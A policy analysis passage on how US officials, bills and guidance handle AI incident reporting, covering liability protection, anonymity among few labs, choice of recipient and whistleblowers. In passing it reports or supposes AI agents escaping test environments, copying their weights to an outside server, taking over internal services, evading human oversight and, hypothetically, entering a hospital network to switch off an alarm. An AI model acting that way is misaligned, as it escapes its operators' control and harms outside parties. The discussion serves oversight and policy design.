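| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs it and helps run a working group on the accord |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary at the Defense Department | Designs the reporting process |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Helps lead it |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Helps lead it |
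| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Helps run the working group on the accord |

Clayton said that members had set up three subcommittees. One coordinates with private infrastructure operators, one handles incident reporting and response, and one examines law enforcement matters. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. That report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

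Michael's process is meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, which makes it closer to a channel for early risk signals than anything in the state laws. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, so the process may rest on the same uncertain authority as the demand.

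The people involved could also make labs cautious. The FTC, whose chair helps lead the task force, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Michael's department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic. The task force has not announced a barrier like the one between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff.

### What the October guidance asks labs to tell others

On 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published their guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Its ten practices are voluntary. Three of them concern telling others about an incident, by coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. Under the guidance, labs should also prepare by setting criteria for judging how serious an incident is, including reporting in their drills, and opening a channel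 for outsiders to report problems. Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police could have used such a channel if they had noticed something odd first and known which lab to contact.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The guidance does not treat agent actions directed by a hostile outsider as the primary cause of a control incident.

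The table applies these definitions and the announced aims of Michael's process to five events.

| Event | October guidance | Michael's planned process |
|---|---|---|
| A model submits visa applications to a live website | Control incident | Probably covered |
| Agents take over one of the lab's own internal services, as at OpenAI in July | Control incident | Probably covered |
| An agent tries to copy its weights to an outside server, and a monitoring tool blocks it | Near miss, or an incident if the attempt itself broke a control | Unclear |
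| A user gets round a chatbot's safeguards | Not a control incident | Covered |
| A test shows that a model can help a novice make a pathogen | Neither | Unclear |

The first three rows improve on California's law, which does not require a lab to report losing control of a model if nobody is hurt. The last row has the same gap as every law in the previous sections, because a model that answers a tester's questions has not disobeyed anyone. It is also somewhat unclear which events count as control incidents. NSA (2026) describes them in its press release as actions "with real-world impacts", and a lab that wanted to avoid reporting could use that phrase to exclude an event on its own network.

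According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. He expects the collected reports to show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. He warns that plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors could use a candid report, and voluntary guidance can't change what a court may admit as evidence.

The process also cannot guarantee that victims hear about an incident. In a 3 December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Unless another law or contract requires prompt notice, a company whose systems a model has entered depends on the lab's goodwill to receive it.

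### The November proposal on liability

In October the administration was using the threat of legal liability to make AI companies behave safely (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). By the task force's meeting on 12 November, officials were advising agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The officials thought existing standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

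The meeting was not public, so this account comes from one unnamed administration official. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relays a Reuters account with a different emphasis. Reuters' source, an administration spokesperson, said members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without worrying about legal consequences. The two accounts may describe separate parts of the same meeting. The difference matters to labs because a rule that protects a bank attacked by an AI agent wouldn't necessarily protect the lab that built the agent.

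On either account, the proposal is non-binding advice to federal agencies. Reuters described a discussion, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection. An agency that accepts the advice would presumably still decide which penalties to waive and for whom.

The proposal covers regulatory action by federal agencies over cyber incidents. Neither account mentions state lawsuits or private claims, and a task force's advice to federal agencies could not block them. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. If a lab reported an incident to Michael's process, a state attorney general or an injured customer could still ask a court for the report.

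In the first section's example of the decision rule, the firm stayed silent when its chance of a legal loss, p, was 0.1, and reported once p fell below 0.06. Suppose every kind of case would cost the firm the same amount, and the federal government removed all of its own share of the risk. The firm would report only if that share was more than 0.04 of the original 0.1, or two fifths, so a lab that mainly feared states and private plaintiffs would still stay silent.

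If agencies promise only not to seek penalties during the 12 months, a lab that reports in June 2027 could still face one in December, since federal agencies generally have five years to seek a penalty. The promise would need to cover any incident reported within the period, however late the agency acts. The FAA's waiver for pilots is also only a policy, but the FAA publishes its terms.

Eastland calls the proposal a turnaround, which fairly describes the administration's tone. But the two positions could still work together. CIRCIA already combines a threat with protection, and a federal scheme for AI could do the same if Congress wrote both into law.

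Michael also told the November meeting about progress on national standards for AI developers, which would cover reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Clayton said more companies could join the accord. Reuters gave no date for another meeting or a decision, and no design for the reporting process seems to have become public by early December.

### Working without CISA

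CISA helped write the October guidance but has had no visible role in the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators. Those operators already send CISA indicators and incident reports, though in modest numbers. CISA has lost about a third of its staff and might struggle to take on AI incidents as well, but a new body would have to build the same relationships from scratch before its 120 days run out.

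Intelligence and defence officials have taken on much of the work instead. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Michael is designing the reporting process, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the guidance. CAISI remains a technical partner. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the November meeting also covered testing models before release, which CAISI does with the NSA. Although CAISI's remit makes it industry's main point of contact, nobody appears to have announced that it will receive incident reports.

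This arrangement has some advantages. The NSA can store details of an unrepaired flaw or a dangerous biological result more securely than most offices, and neither it nor CAISI can fine a lab. But intelligence agencies rarely publish what they do with information, so labs and the public may never learn whether a report led to anything.

Labs could also lose protection from lawsuits, even for reports of stolen passwords and software flaws, if Michael's process sends reports to the Defense Department, where he works. The 2015 Act, which expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it, normally protects only reports sent through the channel that CISA runs, and the Defense Department is the one department that cannot run an alternative.

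## Which protections could work with only a few labs

NASA can hide a pilot's identity among the thousands of people who report to it every month. Hiding a lab's identity is much harder because there are only roughly five labs at the frontier, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

A reporting scheme would be easier to run with only a few labs, because a small office could read everything that five labs sent it. By comparison, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that compulsory cyber incident reporting under CIRCIA, which may cover more than 300,000 organisations, could cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years.

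### Guessing who sent a report

Suppose five labs report to an independent body, which publishes an anonymous warning that one lab's model gave a tester dangerous help with a pathogen. From that alone, an outsider has a one-in-five chance of guessing the lab. If the warning also mentions that the model diagnosed failed experiments from photographs, which only two labs' models can do, the chance rises to one in two. The other lab with such a model would know that its rival sent the report, because it didn't send the report itself.

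The example understates how easily an outsider could identify the reporting lab, because it assumes that all the labs are equally likely to report. If one of the two candidates usually files three times as many reports as the other, the outsider should put the chance that it sent this one at three in four. The lab that reports most often is therefore the easiest to identify.

### Four ways to protect the source

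Publishing the warning six months late makes it harder to connect with visible events, such as a postponed launch. But the detail about photographs still fits only two labs. The other labs also go six months without the warning, so delay suits general lessons better than urgent ones.

The body could instead publish totals. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, recommends replacing narrative text with categories broad enough for each to hold several reports. It acknowledges that this loses detail, and with five labs the loss is large. If the labs send 12 reports a year, 12 specific categories would hold only one report each on average. Four categories would average three each, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from a category as broad as "biology".

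When there are only a few labs, totals can also reveal a lot about each one. If the body announces that three of the five labs have seen the same failure, an outsider can infer that any given lab has a three in five chance of being among them. A lab that hasn't seen the failure can infer that each of the others has a three in four chance. Each of the three would probably be less embarrassed than if it were the only one. But if the body waited for three reports before publishing, it would hold back the earliest signal.

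An intermediary that knows which lab sent a report can ask it follow-up questions and decide how much the other labs need to know. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the government could keep reports confidential but share anonymised findings with developers who would benefit. In the example, the intermediary could leave out the photographs, which would return an outsider's chance of guessing the source to one in five and a rival lab's to one in four. This fails if the rivals need that detail to check their own models. An intermediary that does its own research could also send all five labs the same test to run. If it sent such tests regularly, the labs couldn't tell whether a report had prompted any particular test.

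Finally, the lab could report under its own name to a few officials who are barred from passing the name on. These officials could check the result and question the people who obtained it. A leak would identify the lab, so its protection would depend on the rules for who may read the report and what they may do with it. For reporting a dangerous capability, this looks like the most workable option, because the recipient needs to know which model to examine. The public could still receive broad totals.

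### What three legal protections leave open

Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment, enters a hospital's network and switches off the alarm on a medicine refrigerator. A nurse notices before anything spoils. No patient is harmed, but the hospital spends $300,000 checking its systems. The lab reports the near miss to the government. The table shows what a regulator and the hospital could still do under three kinds of legal protection.

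| Protection for the lab | Regulator | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the act of reporting | Can use the report to fine the lab for poor security | Can sue over the break-in and ask the court for the report, but can't sue the lab for describing the hospital's network in it |
| Bar on using the report as evidence | Can fine the lab if other evidence proves the case | Can sue with its own logs and the lab's ordinary records |
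| Immunity for the underlying conduct | Can study the cause and warn others, but can't fine the lab | Can't recover its $300,000, even if its own logs prove what happened |

Immunity for conduct may also be partial. The FAA's waiver for pilots binds only the FAA, and the White House task force's November proposal would bind only federal agencies. Under a similar rule, the hospital could still sue.

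Immunity for the act of reporting takes very little away from the hospital, but it does little for the lab, whose lawyers mostly fear a lawsuit over the break-in. The effect of a bar on using the report as evidence depends on what other evidence the hospital can find. If nobody tells the hospital whose agent entered its network, it has no one to sue, and the bar protects the lab almost as well as full immunity would. A law with such a bar should therefore also require the lab to notify those affected.

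Courts would have to decide whether the bar on using reports as evidence also covers records, such as activity logs, that a regulator might not have requested without reading the report. If the law forbids such requests, a lab could shield awkward records by mentioning them in a report, but if it allows them, the lab's lawyers still have a reason to advise against reporting.

### The case against broad immunity

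Immunity for the underlying conduct gives a lab the strongest reason to report, but it leaves a hospital harmed by the lab's mistake to cover its own losses. It may also weaken the lab's reason to prevent further mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop of a proposed framework for AI labs. Under that framework, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, so the threat of a lawsuit would matter more.

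In a reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, given how many models had recently escaped their test environments. He adds that air traffic controllers can see what pilots do even if no one files a report, whereas a body that relies on labs to volunteer evidence has no similar leverage. Lawmakers would therefore be granting immunity based largely on a lab's own account.

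But the threat of lawsuits can prevent anyone from learning what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that after an incident, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. If the lab avoids a proper investigation for this reason, the hospital keeps its right to sue, but the same fault may affect another hospital. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, and that safe harbours or other incentives may help.

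This is a good reason to keep the report out of court, but a much weaker reason to cancel the hospital's claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* itself favours disclosure requirements and clearer liability alongside easy, anonymised reporting. Immunity from fines would be easier to defend for near misses that caused outsiders no loss, since nobody would lose compensation.

SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026, would protect labs in far more serious cases. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that it would limit a company's liability for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, provided the company had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A merely careless lab could therefore qualify. Because the required reports are general, the bill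 would give labs little extra reason to report a particular near miss.

### A House bill that bars reports as evidence

The most developed safe harbour for reports is in a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June. His office argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

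Under the bill, developers of models that the Commerce Department designates would have to report a listed event within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred. The list includes capabilities that could materially help someone acquire a biological weapon, if the national security or public safety risk is serious. So a lab would have to report the worrying pathogen test that the state laws and the EU rules don't treat as an incident. The bill also covers a model's attempts to evade human oversight, except for some behaviour that testers deliberately provoke. Its near-miss clause applies when luck, rather than the lab's own safeguards, prevented serious harm.

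The bill combines this duty with strong protection. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the lab, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments could not use the information to regulate the lab or take enforcement action against it. The lab would still be liable for the underlying conduct if someone could prove the case with independently obtained information. In the hospital example, the $300,000 claim would survive, but the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the hospital whose agent was responsible.

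A lab that reported 30 days late could owe up to $60 million, because the maximum penalty is $2 million and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be at most $6 million, compared with $100,000 for a first violation of the state laws.

However, the protection has a large gap, because the bill lets any agency use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department, which would receive the reports, could probably use this exception to impose export controls like those of June 2026. A lab that fears losing several weeks of sales more than a fine would therefore gain less from the bill than it might first expect.

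The bill doesn't attempt anonymity. The department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the danger is imminent or continuing. It could also share reports with other agencies, under the same restrictions on use. Congress needs some oversight of the scheme, but regular totals of the reports would provide much of that oversight with less risk of a leak.

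PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists the bill as H.R. 9477 and shows that two Democrats became cosponsors in August. The site had recorded no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse in January unless this Congress passes it.

### Choosing a recipient

The table compares four possible recipients. The entries are judgements based on the arrangements in earlier sections.

| Recipient | Expertise | Labs' trust | Security clearance | Ability to act |
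|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | High, since it already tests models | Moderate, but lower if it works closely with enforcers | Available at CAISI, which supports classified testing | Can test the model and warn others, but can't compel a fix |
| Independent body without enforcement power | Would have to be built up | Potentially the highest | Would need cleared staff and secure premises | Can only warn and recommend |
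| Industry centre | High, through its members' engineers | Fairly high, though members compete | Usually limited | Members can fix their own models |
| Regulator | Varies from the AI Office's own testers to a state emergency office | Usually the lowest | Varies | Can demand information, impose fines and sometimes restrict a model |

CAISI has the expertise, but it is in the same department as the officials who run export controls, and no barrier separates them like the one between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff. Moving reports to a new body would take time and might cause a fight. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson he expects a turf war over any formal federal lead for AI security.

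The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) already provides a draft of the industry option, a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses modelled on NASA's system. The exchange would notify affected organisations, which the House bill does not require, and could publish tests and detection rules for anyone to reuse. The paper names Cisco, Hugging Face and Nvidia among the contributors, but none of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot.

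In the CircleID article, Gabriel Accascina, who once reported his own airspace violation to ASRS, objects that SAFE lacks a public intermediary like NASA, because participating organisations would run it and governments would only observe. He would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. A company could correct errors and point out dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe. This is a sensible way to limit self-interested secrecy, but with five labs even a carefully written lesson may reveal which lab it came from.

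Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should separate incident reporting under the AI Act from liability and create independent investigation authorities, as aviation does (cited in Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). Ansari warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes the aviation rule as allowing information from major accident investigations to be used only for safety, and not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims against organisations.

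After the Hugging Face breach, an investigator of this kind could have examined OpenAI's logs and published the causes while a regulator built a separate case. That would have been better than an inquiry whose limits OpenAI helped to set. But "separating reporting from liability" could mean any of the three legal protections, and the hospital's claim depends on which one lawmakers choose. Investigators also usually start work after something has gone wrong, so a worrying test result might never reach them. The proposal wouldn't hide the lab's identity either.

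Bommasani and colleagues would send reports to agencies with relevant expertise and authority. They combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, which would help with harms that a lab can't see. But their system would mainly cover events after a model's release and would start with a narrow list of harms. They also suggest exempting a developer from compulsory reporting if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This would reward testing, but it could let the developer leave a danger unreported if the tests missed it. They mention safe harbours but don't specify which legal protection a reporting lab should receive.

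### Reports that could help an attacker

A useful report about the pathogen test might contain instructions that the lab wants to keep from the public. The lab could send a short notice with the model's name, the type of danger and its urgency, and keep the test questions and answers on a secure system for a few specialists.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center to collect such material. Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, once directed the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. She would start with biological risks. Labs would send findings about their models' capabilities, dangerous prompts and outputs, and signs of hostile use, but not proprietary information or logs that identify users. In return, they would receive classified intelligence about real threats, which they can't get from each other. The proposal is therefore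 stronger than most on B, the benefit to the firm that shares.

Hersman also points out that ordinary immunity from lawsuits would not protect labs from export-control laws. These laws restrict the transfer of information that could help someone build a weapon. A lab that sends such information to the wrong recipient may face civil or criminal penalties, so staying silent can be safer. She proposes export-control safe harbours as well as relief from liability, and accepts that some of this may require legislation. To reduce antitrust risk, the centre would combine anonymised data internally instead of having labs exchange it.

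Security clearance limits who can use the results. Clearing private staff is slow, and Hersman expects the cleared group to be small and to include only US citizens. She would therefore use "tear lines", which separate secret details from a version that more people can read. An engineer might learn which kind of question a model should refuse without learning which hostile group had asked it. This won't always be enough, since the person best able to repair a safeguard may need the secret details but not be a US citizen.

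Her centre would rely on named reports and restricted access. She wants firewalls to stop shared data being used for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and would keep the centre separate from foreign intelligence collection. But officials could describe a delayed launch as protective rather than punitive, so the firewall would need to cover delays explicitly. The information she lists mostly concerns misuse by people, and doesn't clearly include an agent that escapes by itself, as in the hospital example.

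### Reports by employees against a lab's wishes

A lab can use the same kind of guesswork to identify an employee who reports without its approval. If eight people saw the pathogen result and managers decided not to report it, the lab has a one-in-eight chance of guessing who told the government. If the report quotes a message that only three of them received, the chance rises to one in three. An intermediary can help by paraphrasing the message, but the employee also needs protection from dismissal.

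Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law. A lab that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may create a serious risk without breaking any law. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a broader range of conduct, and ask whether to include contractors.

Congress has moved in the other direction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that combined incident reporting with whistleblower protection. One of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident improves on California's by including stolen model weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill has a confidential channel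 for reports from developers and the public, which employees could use, but it contains none of the draft's whistleblower protections.

The AI Incident Reporting Act has no whistleblower protections either. Adding them would strengthen its main duty. A lab that expects its staff to speak up faces a higher chance of a penalty for silence (q in the decision rule), so it has more reason to report before the daily penalties accumulate. An employee's separate account would probably also count as independent evidence, so the lab could not suppress it by filing its own report.

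An industry centre would be poorly suited to receive an employee's report, because the employee's own company might help run it. An AI safety institute or an independent body would be better placed, but it would need a legal power to obtain the lab's records. Without that power, it might have to ask the lab for help in checking the employee's claim, which would reveal that someone had spoken.
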